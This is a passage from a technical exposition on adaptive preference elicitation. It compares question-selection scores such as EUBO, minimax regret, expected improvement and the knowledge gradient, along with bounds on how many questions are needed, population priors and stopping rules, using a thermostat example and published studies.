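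For the question "21 or 23?", the better option is worth 1 to the cool type, 1 to the middle type and 0.6 to the warm type. The average is 0.867, the same as before, but this calculation doesn't use Bayes' rule.

The result can fail badly when people make mistakes. EUBO ignores the response model, so it picks "21 or 23?" at any level of noise. At $\tau = 0.5$, that question is worth 0.001, while "21 or 25?" is worth 0.021. *qEUBO* proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the question EUBO picks is worth at most about $0.28\tau$ less than the best question would be with perfect answers. At $\tau = 0.5$ this bound is 0.139, which is more than the best question is worth, so the bound guarantees nothing for this thermostat.

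Moderate noise did less harm in Lin and colleagues' simulations. They tested EUBO on design problems such as vehicle safety, with simulated people who chose the worse option 10% of the time. EUBO did at least as well as every alternative on all the problems in their main test. An information-gain score did nearly as well when the questions covered only results that seemed achievable from the experiments so far. Both scores tended to do worse when the questions could also cover unachievable results. Restricting the questions to realistic options may therefore matter about as much as the choice of score.

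### Minimax regret, for a scheme without a prior

All of these scores need a prior. A scheme without one can still keep the set $U$ of utility functions that agree with every answer so far, and judge each recommendation by its worst case. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define this in three steps. The pairwise regret is the most that the person could lose by getting option $x$ instead of option $y$:

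$$R(x, y) = \max_{u \in U}\,[u(y) - u(x)].$$

The maximum regret of $x$ is its pairwise regret against the most damaging alternative,

$$MR(x) = \max_y R(x, y),$$

and the scheme recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. That smallest value is the minimax regret.

With the three types of thermostat user, a warm user could lose 1 in utility if the scheme recommends 21 degrees, and a cool user could lose 1 if it recommends 25. No user loses more than 0.4 if it recommends 23, so the scheme recommends 23 and the minimax regret is 0.4. The expected loss from the same recommendation was 0.267. An average can't exceed the worst case, so minimax regret is an upper limit on the expected loss of the option it recommends, under any prior that gives probability only to functions in $U$.

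A scheme could choose the question that guarantees the largest fall in minimax regret. This doesn't work for the thermostat, because each of the three possible comparisons has at least one answer that leaves the minimax regret at 0.4.

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) found the same problem in simulations of an agent bidding for three goods. The questions were standard gambles, and utilities ran from 0 to 1. The scheme that required guaranteed progress got stuck within five questions, when the average minimax regret was still 0.8.

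They had much more success choosing questions by the expected fall in minimax regret. This requires a probability for each answer, which they got by treating all remaining utilities as equally likely. After 20 questions, the average minimax regret was below 0.1. The actual loss was already below 0.1 after five questions, so the recommendations were much better than minimax regret guaranteed.

This scheme uses a prior only to choose questions. If the prior is wrong, the scheme may ask more questions than necessary, but its guarantee about the recommendation still holds.

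The current-solution strategy needs no prior, even for choosing questions. It asks the person to choose between the current recommendation and its strongest challenger, the option that produces the recommendation's maximum regret. For the thermostat, 21 and 25 are equally strong challengers to 23, so the scheme could start with "21 or 23?". If the user says "21", they must be the cool type and the regret falls to zero. If they say "23", the minimax regret is still 0.4, but only 25 could now cause it. The next question is therefore "23 or 25?", and the answer determines which setting to recommend.

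Boutilier and colleagues proposed this comparison version but did not test it. Their experiments used yes-or-no questions about whether the utility of a combination of features was above some number, which a scheme can phrase as a standard gamble. The current-solution strategy selected the feature combination with the widest range of possible utilities from those in the recommendation and its challenger. The question was then whether that combination's utility was above the midpoint of its range.

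They tried it on a car rental problem with 62 billion possible configurations and a house-buying problem with 48 million, with 45 simulated users for each. The percentages below give average minimax regret relative to the utility of the best option.

| Problem | Regret at the start | Regret after questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 18% | Under 2% after 80 questions, almost zero after 160 |
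| House buying | 40% | Under 5% after about 120 questions |

Boutilier and colleagues say they made the problems this large to test the limits of computation. Nobody would answer 80 questions to rent a car, so the comparison with other strategies is more useful than the number of questions. One alternative, closely related to the polyhedral methods that cut down the set of possible weights, always asked about the widest range anywhere in the utility function. It had the best theoretical guarantee of the strategies they tried, but it did much worse in practice because it asked about combinations of features that no available product had.

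The current-solution strategy took 83 seconds to choose each question about car rental. Limiting it to five seconds made almost no difference to the results.

Minimax regret has well-known faults. Adding a new option can change which of the old ones it recommends, and it gives a far-fetched utility function as much influence as a likely one. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a believable prior over utility functions is hard to obtain, and that some clients want a guarantee, such as procurement buyers who don't want to risk missing savings even when that is unlikely.

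Another weakness is that the basic method treats every answer as true. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) allows for a limited amount of error in the answers and uses ordinary comparisons. A typical survey has about ten questions. The paper applies the method to a Los Angeles agency that must divide scarce housing among people without homes. The agency's staff can choose between two allocation policies but find it very hard to state all their priorities. A guaranteed limit on the worst outcome makes more sense there than in a film recommender, because a bad policy affects thousands of people.

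### Expected improvement

Expected improvement comes from problems in which a scheme tries one option at a time and keeps the best. It is the expected amount by which a new option beats the best one so far, counting shortfalls as zero. If the utility of option $x$ has a normal posterior with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, and the best utility so far is $\mu^*$, then

$$EI(x) = (\mu(x) - \mu^*)\,\Phi(z) + s(x)\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - \mu^*}{s(x)},$$

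where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function.

The first term rewards options with high estimates, and the second rewards uncertainty. Suppose the best option so far has a utility of 0.7. A new option with an estimate of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of only 0.0004, because its true utility would have to be more than two standard deviations above its estimate to beat 0.7. An option with an estimate of 0.5 but a standard deviation of 0.3 has an expected improvement of 0.045. Awalgaonkar and colleagues used a version of this score to choose office temperatures.

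Expected improvement is measured against the best utility found so far, but comparisons never reveal that value. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) therefore replaced it with the highest estimated utility among the options already shown. Their scheme asks the person to compare the option with that estimate to the one with the highest expected improvement. They built it for digital artists, who know how a surface should look but not which rendering settings would produce it.

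In a test of the scheme, five people had to find a target image among 38 materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. Each method had 50 trials, and neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which method was in use.

| How the scheme chose the new image | Average clicks to find the target |
|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 8.6 |
| Greatest uncertainty about its utility | 17.9 |
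| Random, but spread evenly over the settings | 18.4 |

Asking about the most uncertain option was hardly better than choosing at random. Brochu and colleagues suspect that this method kept picking extreme settings, which reveal little about the other settings. The study is good evidence that a scheme looking for a favourite shouldn't try to learn everything, but weaker evidence about taste, because the participants could see the target and didn't have to work out what they liked. The method also scored options by uncertainty rather than information gain, which might have done better.

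A later adaptation of expected improvement chooses both options in a question by how much the better of the two is expected to improve on the best option so far. *qEUBO* explains that this can go wrong because the method avoids showing well-known good options. Such an option is hardly worth measuring again when utility can be measured directly, but in a comparison it is a natural reference for judging a new one. In simulations, the method's progress tended to stall after a promising start. The paper also proves that for some problems the method's expected loss never falls below a fixed positive amount, however many questions it asks. Brochu and colleagues' version always shows the current best option, so it doesn't leave out this reference in the same way.

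### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient is the expected rise in the best estimated utility after one more answer. For preference queries, it has the same formula as the value of information. Researchers in Bayesian optimization usually apply it to a Gaussian process, a model in which the utilities of any set of options have a joint normal distribution and similar options tend to have similar utilities. But the posterior is no longer normal after a comparison, and EUBO is one way to avoid this difficulty.

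Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed that the exact calculation is possible after all. They choose the units of utility so that the noise in a comparison, $\varepsilon$, has a standard deviation of 1. Under the probit model, a person who chooses $a$ over $b$ has revealed that

$$u(a) - u(b) + \varepsilon \ge 0.$$

The left side is normal, and so is the utility of any other option $x$. Statisticians already had a formula for the average of one normal variable when a related one is known to be positive. Applied here, it gives the new estimate for every option:

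$$E[u(x) \mid a \succ b] = \mu(x) + \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[u(x),\, u(a) - u(b)]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[u(a) - u(b)] + 1}}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[u(a) - u(b)] + 1}}.$$

For example, suppose $a$ and $b$ have equal estimates and independent utilities, each with variance 1. Then $t = 0$, the first fraction is 0.798, and the square root is $\sqrt{3}$. If the person chooses $a$, the estimate for $a$ rises by $0.798/\sqrt{3} = 0.46$ and the estimate for $b$ falls by the same amount. If a third option's utility also has variance 1, and is correlated 0.5 with $a$'s utility and uncorrelated with $b$'s, its estimate rises by 0.23.

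The scheme does the same for the opposite answer, finds the best option under each answer, and weights the two results by the probabilities of the answers. To save time, it runs a single optimization over the two options to show and the two it would recommend afterwards, one for each answer. The method is exact only for this one step, because the Gaussian process it starts from only approximates what the earlier answers revealed.

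Wu and Gardner tested the score on six mathematical functions with two to seven inputs. They added enough noise to make 10% of comparisons among the best 1% of options wrong, and repeated the tests with 30%. At the lower noise level, the knowledge gradient beat EUBO, expected improvement and random questions on five of the six functions after 100 questions. It beat nearly all of them at the higher level too. Expected improvement was also competitive with EUBO, which is surprising because it stalled in the *qEUBO* experiments. The two papers used different implementations, and the earlier experiments ran to 150 questions.

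They also describe a case in which the knowledge gradient does slightly worse than EUBO, using a two-input function with error-free answers. After 50 questions, the option it recommended was 0.0191 below the maximum, compared with 0.0182 for EUBO. That difference is negligible, but its cause could matter more elsewhere. The knowledge gradient calculation assumed a noise level of 1, which would make answers about similar options nearly random, so the method avoided those comparisons. EUBO assumed no noise and asked about options very close to the peak, which worked because the answers were reliable. The thermostat at $\tau = 0.5$ shows the opposite error, in which EUBO treats unreliable answers as reliable.

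### Which score suits which problem?

Value of information is the natural choice for a scheme with a believable prior, a short list of options and one decision to make. If there are many options or they are continuous, and the scheme learns from comparisons, EUBO is the simplest substitute as long as people rarely make mistakes in their answers. If they often make mistakes, the knowledge gradient is better, but only if the scheme has a reasonable estimate of how often.

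Expected improvement fits problems in which the person tries one option at a time, such as a room temperature. If expected improvement is used to choose comparisons instead, each question should include the current favourite. Minimax regret fits problems in which the answers are reliable enough to rule out possible utility functions, and either nobody can defend a prior or a bad recommendation would do serious harm.

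Information gain is still useful when the decision isn't fixed yet. For example, an assistant that will choose films for someone for years can't know which facts about their taste will matter. Information gain is also a sensible fallback when every question has zero value only because no single answer would change the recommendation.

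## How few questions can be enough?

A truthful choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, whichever score a scheme uses to choose its questions. After $k$ such answers, a scheme can distinguish at most $2^k$ possibilities, so twenty questions could pick out one utility function from about a million. This sets a minimum number of questions, and good questions can get close to it if people don't make mistakes.

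### Halving the possible weights

Suppose a person's utility is a weighted sum of $m$ attributes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that a scheme can find the weights to within a distance $\varepsilon$ after about $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ truthful comparisons.

The proof uses binary search. As with the renter's triangle, the possible weights have one dimension fewer than there are attributes, so the scheme uses $m - 1$ perpendicular axes. It takes one axis at a time, and each question cuts the remaining region halfway along that axis, as the polyhedral cuts do. Once the region's width along that axis is at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}$, the scheme moves to the next one.

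The true weights must then lie in a box with sides no longer than $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}$. Half the diagonal of that box is at most $\varepsilon$, so its centre is within $\varepsilon$ of the true weights.

With five attributes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, there are four axes and the target width is 0.1. The region starts out at most $\sqrt{2}$ wide, which is the distance between the weights of two people who each care about only one attribute, but not the same one. Halving the width four times reduces it from 1.41 to 0.09, so four axes take 16 questions. If the error is spread evenly, each weight is then off by at most 0.045. Halving the error takes four more questions, one per axis, and an error of 0.01 takes 32 questions.

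This guarantee is much stronger than that of the coordinate-wise polyhedral method, which guarantees only a 13% smaller radius after four questions about five attributes. Four perpendicular cuts through the centre of that method's ball can leave a piece that is still quite long, whereas the same cuts halve a box's length in every direction.

But the scheme has to be free to choose its questions. Ge and colleagues give an example in which one option in every pair is better on all attributes. Everyone picks that option, so no number of truthful answers reveals anything about the weights. Halving also needs options with exactly the right differences between their scores, and a real catalogue may not contain them.

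### How mistakes raise the count

If people answer wrongly with the same probability $p$ however easy the question is, the extra cost is moderate. An answer then carries at most

$$C(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 0.53 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.12 for $p = 0.3$. Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, show that picking the right one of $M$ equally likely functions, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, takes on average at least about

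$$\frac{\log_2 M}{C(p)} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{C_1(p)}, \qquad C_1(p) = (1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$$

questions. Roughly, the first term is the cost of finding a strong candidate and the second is the cost of confirming it. For 1,000 functions and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives 10 questions if people never make mistakes, 21 if they get 10% of answers wrong and 98 if they get 30% wrong. Learning weights under a fixed error rate is similar. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) describes a method for which the count still grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

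In practice, however, halving leads to more and more near-ties, where mistakes are most common. Ge and colleagues deal with this by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If $F$ is the response curve, such as the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model, the hardest question that still matters gets the right answer with probability

$$p_0 = F\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{m-1}}\right).$$

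The number of repeats grows as $\log(1/\delta)/(p_0 - \tfrac12)^2$. Their theorem gives this as the total number of questions, but the proof also multiplies it by the number of halvings, so the total is roughly

$$m\log\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{(p_0-\frac12)^2} \cdot \log\frac1\delta.$$

For five attributes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two options in the hardest question differ in utility by 0.05. Under Bradley-Terry with $\tau = 0.1$, people answer it correctly 62% of the time, and the middle factor is 67. With $\tau = 1$, they answer correctly only 51% of the time, and the factor is about 6,400. Sixteen halvings would therefore take about 1,000 answers with $\tau = 0.1$ and about 100,000 with $\tau = 1$, before multiplying by the factor for $\delta$.

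Nobody would answer that many questions, and someone who heard the same one 67 times would probably repeat their first answer. The bound is also pessimistic, because a majority vote ignores how often the person chose each option, which is evidence about the size of the utility difference. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) for a method that uses this evidence by fitting the weights to all the answers at once. Under Bradley-Terry, the method needs a number of answers roughly proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$, even if the pairs are random, as long as they are varied enough.

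That is fewer than repeating and voting would take, but halving the error still requires four times as many answers, instead of just four more. A scheme that only has to make a good recommendation can skip many of these questions, because if two options are so close that the person keeps wavering between them, recommending the wrong one does little harm.

### What structure saves

A scheme needs fewer questions if it can rule out most utility functions before it starts. Suppose a thermostat has 16 settings and its user answers truthfully. If the utility function could have any shape, finding the favourite takes 15 comparisons, because every other setting has to lose at least once. If the function has a single peak, as the office temperature study assumed, four comparisons are enough. The scheme asks which of the two middle settings the user prefers, keeps the half containing that setting,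 and repeats.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends this idea to several dimensions. It assumes that the items are points on a known map and that a person prefers whichever item is closer to their own ideal point. Without a map, ranking 100 films generally takes at least 525 comparisons. On a two-dimensional map, only about 12 million rankings are possible, so the minimum falls to 24.

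Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm gets within a constant factor of this minimum on average. It goes through the pairs in sequence and skips any whose answer follows from the map and the earlier answers. With randomly chosen pairs, you would have to ask about almost all 4,950 to be sure of the full ranking. They compare the task to an eye test, in which the doctor finds the right lenses among millions of prescriptions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times.

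Estimating a person's ideal point is easier than ranking every option, so asking random questions is less wasteful. *As you like it* (2018) shows that the number of suitably distributed random comparisons needed is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the permitted error. Choosing the comparisons adaptively reduces that number substantially.

Fewer questions are also needed if the attributes are additive, meaning that each contributes separately to the total utility. An apartment described by five attributes with four levels each has 1,024 possible versions, and without any structure each version needs its own utility. With additive attributes, there are only 15 numbers to learn, three for each attribute relative to its lowest level. However, the assumption may be false. A renter might want a parking space only if the apartment is far from the centre, and an additive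 model can't represent that preference however many questions the renter answers.

### What a prior from other people saves

Knowing other people's preferences can also reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose records show that 90% of users of the three-setting thermostat are cool types, and 5% each are middle and warm types. Under the scheme, the first question is "21 or 23?", and only users who answer "23" get a second question, "23 or 25?". If users answer truthfully, the scheme identifies their type after 1.1 questions on average, compared with 1.67 when the types are equally common.

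Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tested population priors on seven datasets of choices by real people, covering travel, cars, beer and credit cards. They set aside 100 people in each dataset and fitted a model to everyone else's choices. For US car buyers choosing among three vehicles, the model's predictions were right 64.0% of the time before it had seen any of the buyer's own choices. A prior with no information about preferences was right 33.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. The population prior was more accurate in all seven datasets, by at least 11 percentage points. Its lead narrowed as more of each person's own choices were observed.

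A new product has no earlier users to learn from, so Arcanjo and colleagues also asked a language model to guess people's preferences, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They scored the resulting prior by log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. On this measure, it did as well as a survey of about 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. On accuracy, it matched a survey of about six people at most, except on the beer dataset. Even a small survey is therefore a good substitute for the language model's guesses.

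Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, avoid defining a utility function by training a language model on earlier people's answers to predict how a new person would answer questions they haven't been asked. Their method then picks the question whose answer should most reduce the model's uncertainty about that person's other answers.

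### Five questions with CAPE

The clearest evidence of how much a population prior contributes comes from CAPE, a system described in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026). In the paper's task, an AI assistant has to explain the answer to a medical, mathematical, social or commonsense problem the way a particular user would like. Each problem has 20 to 30 criteria that might matter, such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples, but a typical user cares about only two to four.

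CAPE assumes that a hidden variable $z$, which stands for the kind of user, explains why some preferences go together. Given $z$ and the problem $x$, the preferences $v_c$ on the different criteria are independent:

$$P(v_1, \ldots, v_C \mid z, x) = \prod_{c} P(v_c \mid c, z, x).$$

In the version used for the main results, $z$ lists the criteria asked about so far and the user's answers. A linear regression for each criterion predicts the user's preference from this list. For example, when one user strongly rejected a conversational tone, CAPE raised its estimate of their interest in formal definitions and asked about that next. CAPE learns the regression weights from earlier users' complete profiles, which record what each user wanted on every criterion they cared about, and it doesn't retrain for a new user.

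After five questions, CAPE predicts the user's whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the explanation. Another call to GPT-4.1 judges how well the explanation matches the user's true profile. On the scale below, an explanation written without any information about the user scores 0, and one written with the full profile scores 100.

| Method | Questions | Medical | Maths | Social | Commonsense | Average |
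|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise that CAPE scored 12 points higher than an eight-billion-parameter language model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the final explanation. CAPE has only about 12,000 parameters, but it learns from every preference in a profile. The language model received a single score at the end of each conversation, which doesn't show which questions were useful. On the maths problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions.

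The population average beat reinforcement learning without any questions. CAPE asked five questions and scored only about five points higher than the population average, so most of its score came from information about what users in general want.

A further experiment measured the effects of the learned correlations and adaptive question selection separately. Without the correlations, CAPE improved very slowly on the population average, however many questions it asked. With them, five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap left by the population average, and five random questions closed 21%. Random selection needed six questions to match five adaptive ones. The four adaptive rules, including information gain, differed by at most 0.04 on the judge's five-point scale, about as much as scores varied between trials.

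The choice of question can still matter. CAPE's model used only 15 criteria per problem, so five random questions covered a third of them. In Jamieson and Nowak's ranking problem, five random pairs would cover only about 0.1% of the 4,950 possible pairs.

The users were also simulated by language models, which worked from written profiles and gave brief, consistent answers. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences can be noisy, inconsistent or changing, and that they didn't test such preferences.

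### When the person is unusual

A population prior reduces the number of questions needed by treating each new person as probably similar to earlier ones, so it can produce wrong estimates of an unusual person's preferences. Bose and colleagues warn that an explanation suited to the average user fails for people who differ from that user. Their results provide little evidence about the most unusual users, because they removed every criterion that fewer than three users cared about and reported averages over everyone else.

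For example, suppose 90% of thermostat users are cool types and answers follow Bradley-Terry with $\tau = 0.5$. Without asking anything, the scheme recommends 21 degrees, with an expected loss of only 0.075. No single answer to any of the three comparisons would change this recommendation, so a scheme that goes by value of information never asks. A warm user then gets the worst possible setting, with a loss of 1. Even if the scheme did ask "21 or 25?", a warm user would have to say "25" twice before it recommended 25. If the three types had been equally likely at the start, one such answer would have been enough.

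A mismatched prior can also lead to poor questions. *Knowing what to know* (2023) points out that in adaptive experiments, the prior affects both what the researcher concludes from the answers and which questions come next.

Arcanjo and colleagues provide some evidence from real choices, although they average over people and don't single out the unusual ones. They asked the language model about each person eight times and used the spread of its guesses as the width of the prior, which made the prior far too confident. After six real choices, its log-loss was 0.765, compared with 0.624 for a wider prior. They also tested AutoElicit, an older method that gets its priors from a language model too. When people chose between a petrol car and an electric one, AutoElicit's prior predicted 41.1% of first choices correctly, compared with 48.5% for the prior with no information.

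A wider prior gives an unusual person's answers more influence, but it means everyone else has to answer more questions. Another option is to use population data only to choose the questions, as Wang and Boutilier's minimax regret scheme could, and to base the recommendation on the person's own answers.

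## When would an ideal Bayesian stop asking?

The number of questions a scheme needs depends on how accurate its estimate has to be. The scheme can calculate the right accuracy if it is given the burden each question places on the person. An ideal Bayesian, with a correct prior, a correct response model and unlimited computing power, would keep asking as long as the expected improvement in the final choice from some plan of further questions outweighed the burden of answering them.

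Chajewska and colleagues used a simpler rule that stops once the expected loss is small enough, without needing a value for the burden of asking. This can lead to too many questions or too few, even for a thermostat with three settings.

### A loss threshold and a cost per question

Let $P$ be the current posterior and $\hat{x}$ the estimated optimum. The expected loss from stopping now is

$$L(P) = \sum_u P(u)\,\Bigl[\max_x u(x) - u(\hat{x})\Bigr],$$

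and the threshold rule stops when $L(P) \le \delta$, for some $\delta$ chosen in advance.

For the three equally likely types of thermostat user, the expected loss starts at 0.267. Suppose users answer truthfully and the first question is "21 or 23?". If a user says "21", they are the cool type and the expected loss falls to zero. If they say "23", they could be the middle or the warm type, and the expected loss falls to 0.2. A scheme with a threshold of 0.25 stops after either answer. With a threshold of 0.1, users who said "23" get a second question, "23 or 25?", which identifies their type.

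The ideal rule needs a cost $c(q)$ for each question, in the same units as utility. If the scheme plans perfectly, the net utility that the person can expect is

$$V(P) = \max\Bigl\{\max_x E_P[u(x)],\;\; \max_q \Bigl[-c(q) + \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,V(P_r)\Bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $P_r$ is the posterior after answer $r$. The scheme compares recommending the best option now with asking the best next question, paying for it, and continuing to plan perfectly from there. It stops when recommending now is at least as good.

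The table compares the results when every question costs 0.15.

| What the scheme does | Average number of questions | Expected utility of the setting | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 0 | 0.733 | 0 | 0.733 |
| Uses a threshold of 0.25 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.150 | 0.717 |
| Uses a threshold of 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Follows the ideal rule | 1.67 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

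The threshold of 0.25 does worse than asking nothing. The scheme asks a question worth 0.133 on its own, although answering it lowers the user's utility by 0.15, and then stops when another question would be worth 0.2. The threshold of 0.1 matches the ideal rule only by luck. If each answer lowered utility by 0.2 instead, the scheme would still ask the same number of questions, and users would end up with a net utility of 0.667, compared with 0.733 if they answered none.

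Even perfect knowledge of the person's utility function would only eliminate the expected loss, so no plan of further questions can be worth more than that loss. An ideal Bayesian therefore stops if the expected loss is smaller than the burden of asking the least burdensome question.

A large expected loss is no reason to continue if the available questions can't reduce it. For example, the person might answer almost at random, or the available questions might not distinguish between the two types that remain plausible. A scheme that stops only when the expected loss falls below a threshold could then keep asking indefinitely, so it also needs a query budget.

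A threshold can still be more practical, because a clinic may find it easier to decide how good its recommendations should be than how much a patient's time is worth. But both rules average losses over people with different utility functions, which requires a common unit that is hard to justify.

### What goes wrong when a scheme looks one question ahead

The formula for $V$ refers to itself, so computing it means considering every question, every answer, every follow-up question and so on. With ten possible questions and two answers to each, there are 20 question-answer pairs at each step and 3.2 million possible sequences after five steps.

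One-step look-ahead avoids this by assuming that the next question will be the last. It asks the question whose value of information exceeds its cost by the most, and stops if no question's value exceeds its cost.

In the thermostat example, "21 or 23?" and "23 or 25?" are each worth 0.133 at the start, and "21 or 25?" is worth 0.100. At a cost of 0.15, none of them is worth asking, so one-step look-ahead sets the thermostat to 23 degrees and stops. An ideal Bayesian would work backwards from the possible answers instead:

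1. If the user answers "21" to "21 or 23?", the scheme knows that they are the cool type and can give them a utility of 1.
2. If the user answers "23", the scheme could stop with an expected utility of 0.8. It could also ask "23 or 25?", which would raise the utility to 1 at a cost of 0.15. This leaves 0.85, so asking is better.
3. At the start, asking "21 or 23?" is therefore worth $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.85 - 0.15 = 0.750$, compared with 0.733 for stopping.

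One-step look-ahead assumes that the scheme stops after the answer "23", so it uses 0.80 instead of 0.85 in the last step. This lowers the total to 0.717 and makes stopping look better. But the full two-question plan gains 0.267, which is more than its expected cost of 0.25. The expected cost is only 0.25 because a third of users never get the second question.

One-step look-ahead stops too early here only when a question costs between 0.133 and 0.16. Below that range, the first question is worth asking by itself, and above it, the whole plan costs more than it is worth. One-step look-ahead never asks a question when stopping would be better, because it asks only if asking that one question and then stopping is better than stopping now.

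The losses can be larger in other problems. Boutilier gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes and dislikes the other four, and all six neighbouring pairs are equally likely to be the loved pair. The utilities average 0.95 for a loved outcome and 0.05 for a disliked one. The scheme can choose a bet on any neighbouring pair, which gives the person either outcome with equal probability, or a seventh, safe outcome with an average utility of 0.75.

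Before any questions, every bet has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe outcome is best. Suppose one answer then shows that the person loves outcome 6. The other loved outcome must be 5 or 1, and a bet on either pair has an expected utility of 0.725, still less than the safe outcome's 0.75. No other single answer changes the recommendation either, so one-step look-ahead asks nothing and picks the safe outcome.

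But two or three answers are enough to identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. With reliable answers, this takes 2.67 questions on average. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, the plan gains 0.20 for about 0.05, so one-step look-ahead gives up a net utility of nearly 0.15. (Boutilier's simulated users also gave wrong answers 3% of the time, which would reduce the gain a little.)

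### Elicitation as a problem with a hidden state

Boutilier used this example to argue for treating the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model for choosing a sequence of actions when the true state of the world is hidden. Applied to elicitation, it has four parts:

- The hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout.
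- The actions are the questions and the final decisions. A question leaves the hidden state unchanged, and a decision ends the process.
- The observations are the person's answers, which can be wrong.
- The scheme pays the cost of each question and receives the expected utility of the decision it makes at the end.

The solution is a policy that specifies the best action for every possible posterior. It needs no separate stopping rule, because questioning ends when the best action is a decision rather than another question. Boutilier's equations match the formula for $V$, except that they also allow a discount factor, which gives later rewards slightly less weight.

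Standard methods for solving POMDPs don't work here, because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and infinitely many probabilities that a standard gamble could use. Boutilier therefore trained approximate value functions in advance, one for each outcome a question could be about. In a test with four outcomes and six possible decisions, most of the training took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer. Choosing an action during an interview took a few hundredths of a second.

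The approximations were too rough for the program to stop reliably. In the ring example, they sometimes overestimated the value of a question, and the program kept asking about the same outcome when it already had enough information to make the best decision. In other tests, it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Approximate long-range planning can thus lead to too many questions, whereas one-step look-ahead can lead to too few. Boutilier left a systematic comparison of the two methods to a longer version of the paper.

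A scheme could also look two or three questions ahead during the interview itself. Boutilier notes that Chajewska and colleagues' method would allow this, although the person would have to wait for the calculations. If the expected loss is smaller than the burden of answering a question, the scheme can stop, and if a single question is already worth that burden, the scheme can ask it. It only needs to look further ahead when the expected loss is large enough to continue but no single question is worth asking on its own.

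### A loss threshold for prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues tested their threshold rule on decisions about prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or no test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, and can then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is more accurate than amniocentesis and can be done earlier in the pregnancy, but it is riskier. A miscarriage or termination may reduce the chance of a later pregnancy.

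The scheme has to recommend a strategy, which specifies the test and what to do after each result. The best strategy depends on the woman's utilities for the model's 108 outcomes and on her age, because the risk of an abnormality rises with age.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the scheme on 51 utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. They used five-fold cross-validation, estimating the prior from four groups of women and testing the scheme on the fifth, with each group serving once as the test group. The prior gave each outcome's utility its own normal distribution because there were too few women to estimate correlations between the utilities. They ran the test separately for each maternal age, assuming that utilities don't change with age.

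Each question was a yes-or-no standard gamble about one outcome at one probability, and was chosen by its one-step value of information. There are infinitely many probabilities to choose from, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the utilities are independent, the most valuable probability to ask about is always a point where two strategies are equally good, so the scheme has to check only a limited number.

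It then estimated the expected loss by Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces an average that is too hard to calculate with an average over random draws:

1. Draw a utility function at random from the current posterior.
2. Find the best strategy for a woman with that utility function.
3. Calculate how much utility she would lose by following the recommended strategy instead.
4. Repeat this many times and average the losses.

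The scheme stopped when the average fell below the threshold. It used value of information only to choose questions, so it could keep asking even when no single answer would change the recommendation. But every question would then score zero, so the scores couldn't help it choose between them.

Chajewska and colleagues tried two thresholds on a utility scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best). The ranges in the table cover the averages for different ages.

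| Threshold | Average number of questions | Fewest and most | Average actual loss | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3 to 3.9 | 2 and 16 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 5.9 to 9.0 | 3 and 16 | 0.001 to 0.015 | 0.087 |

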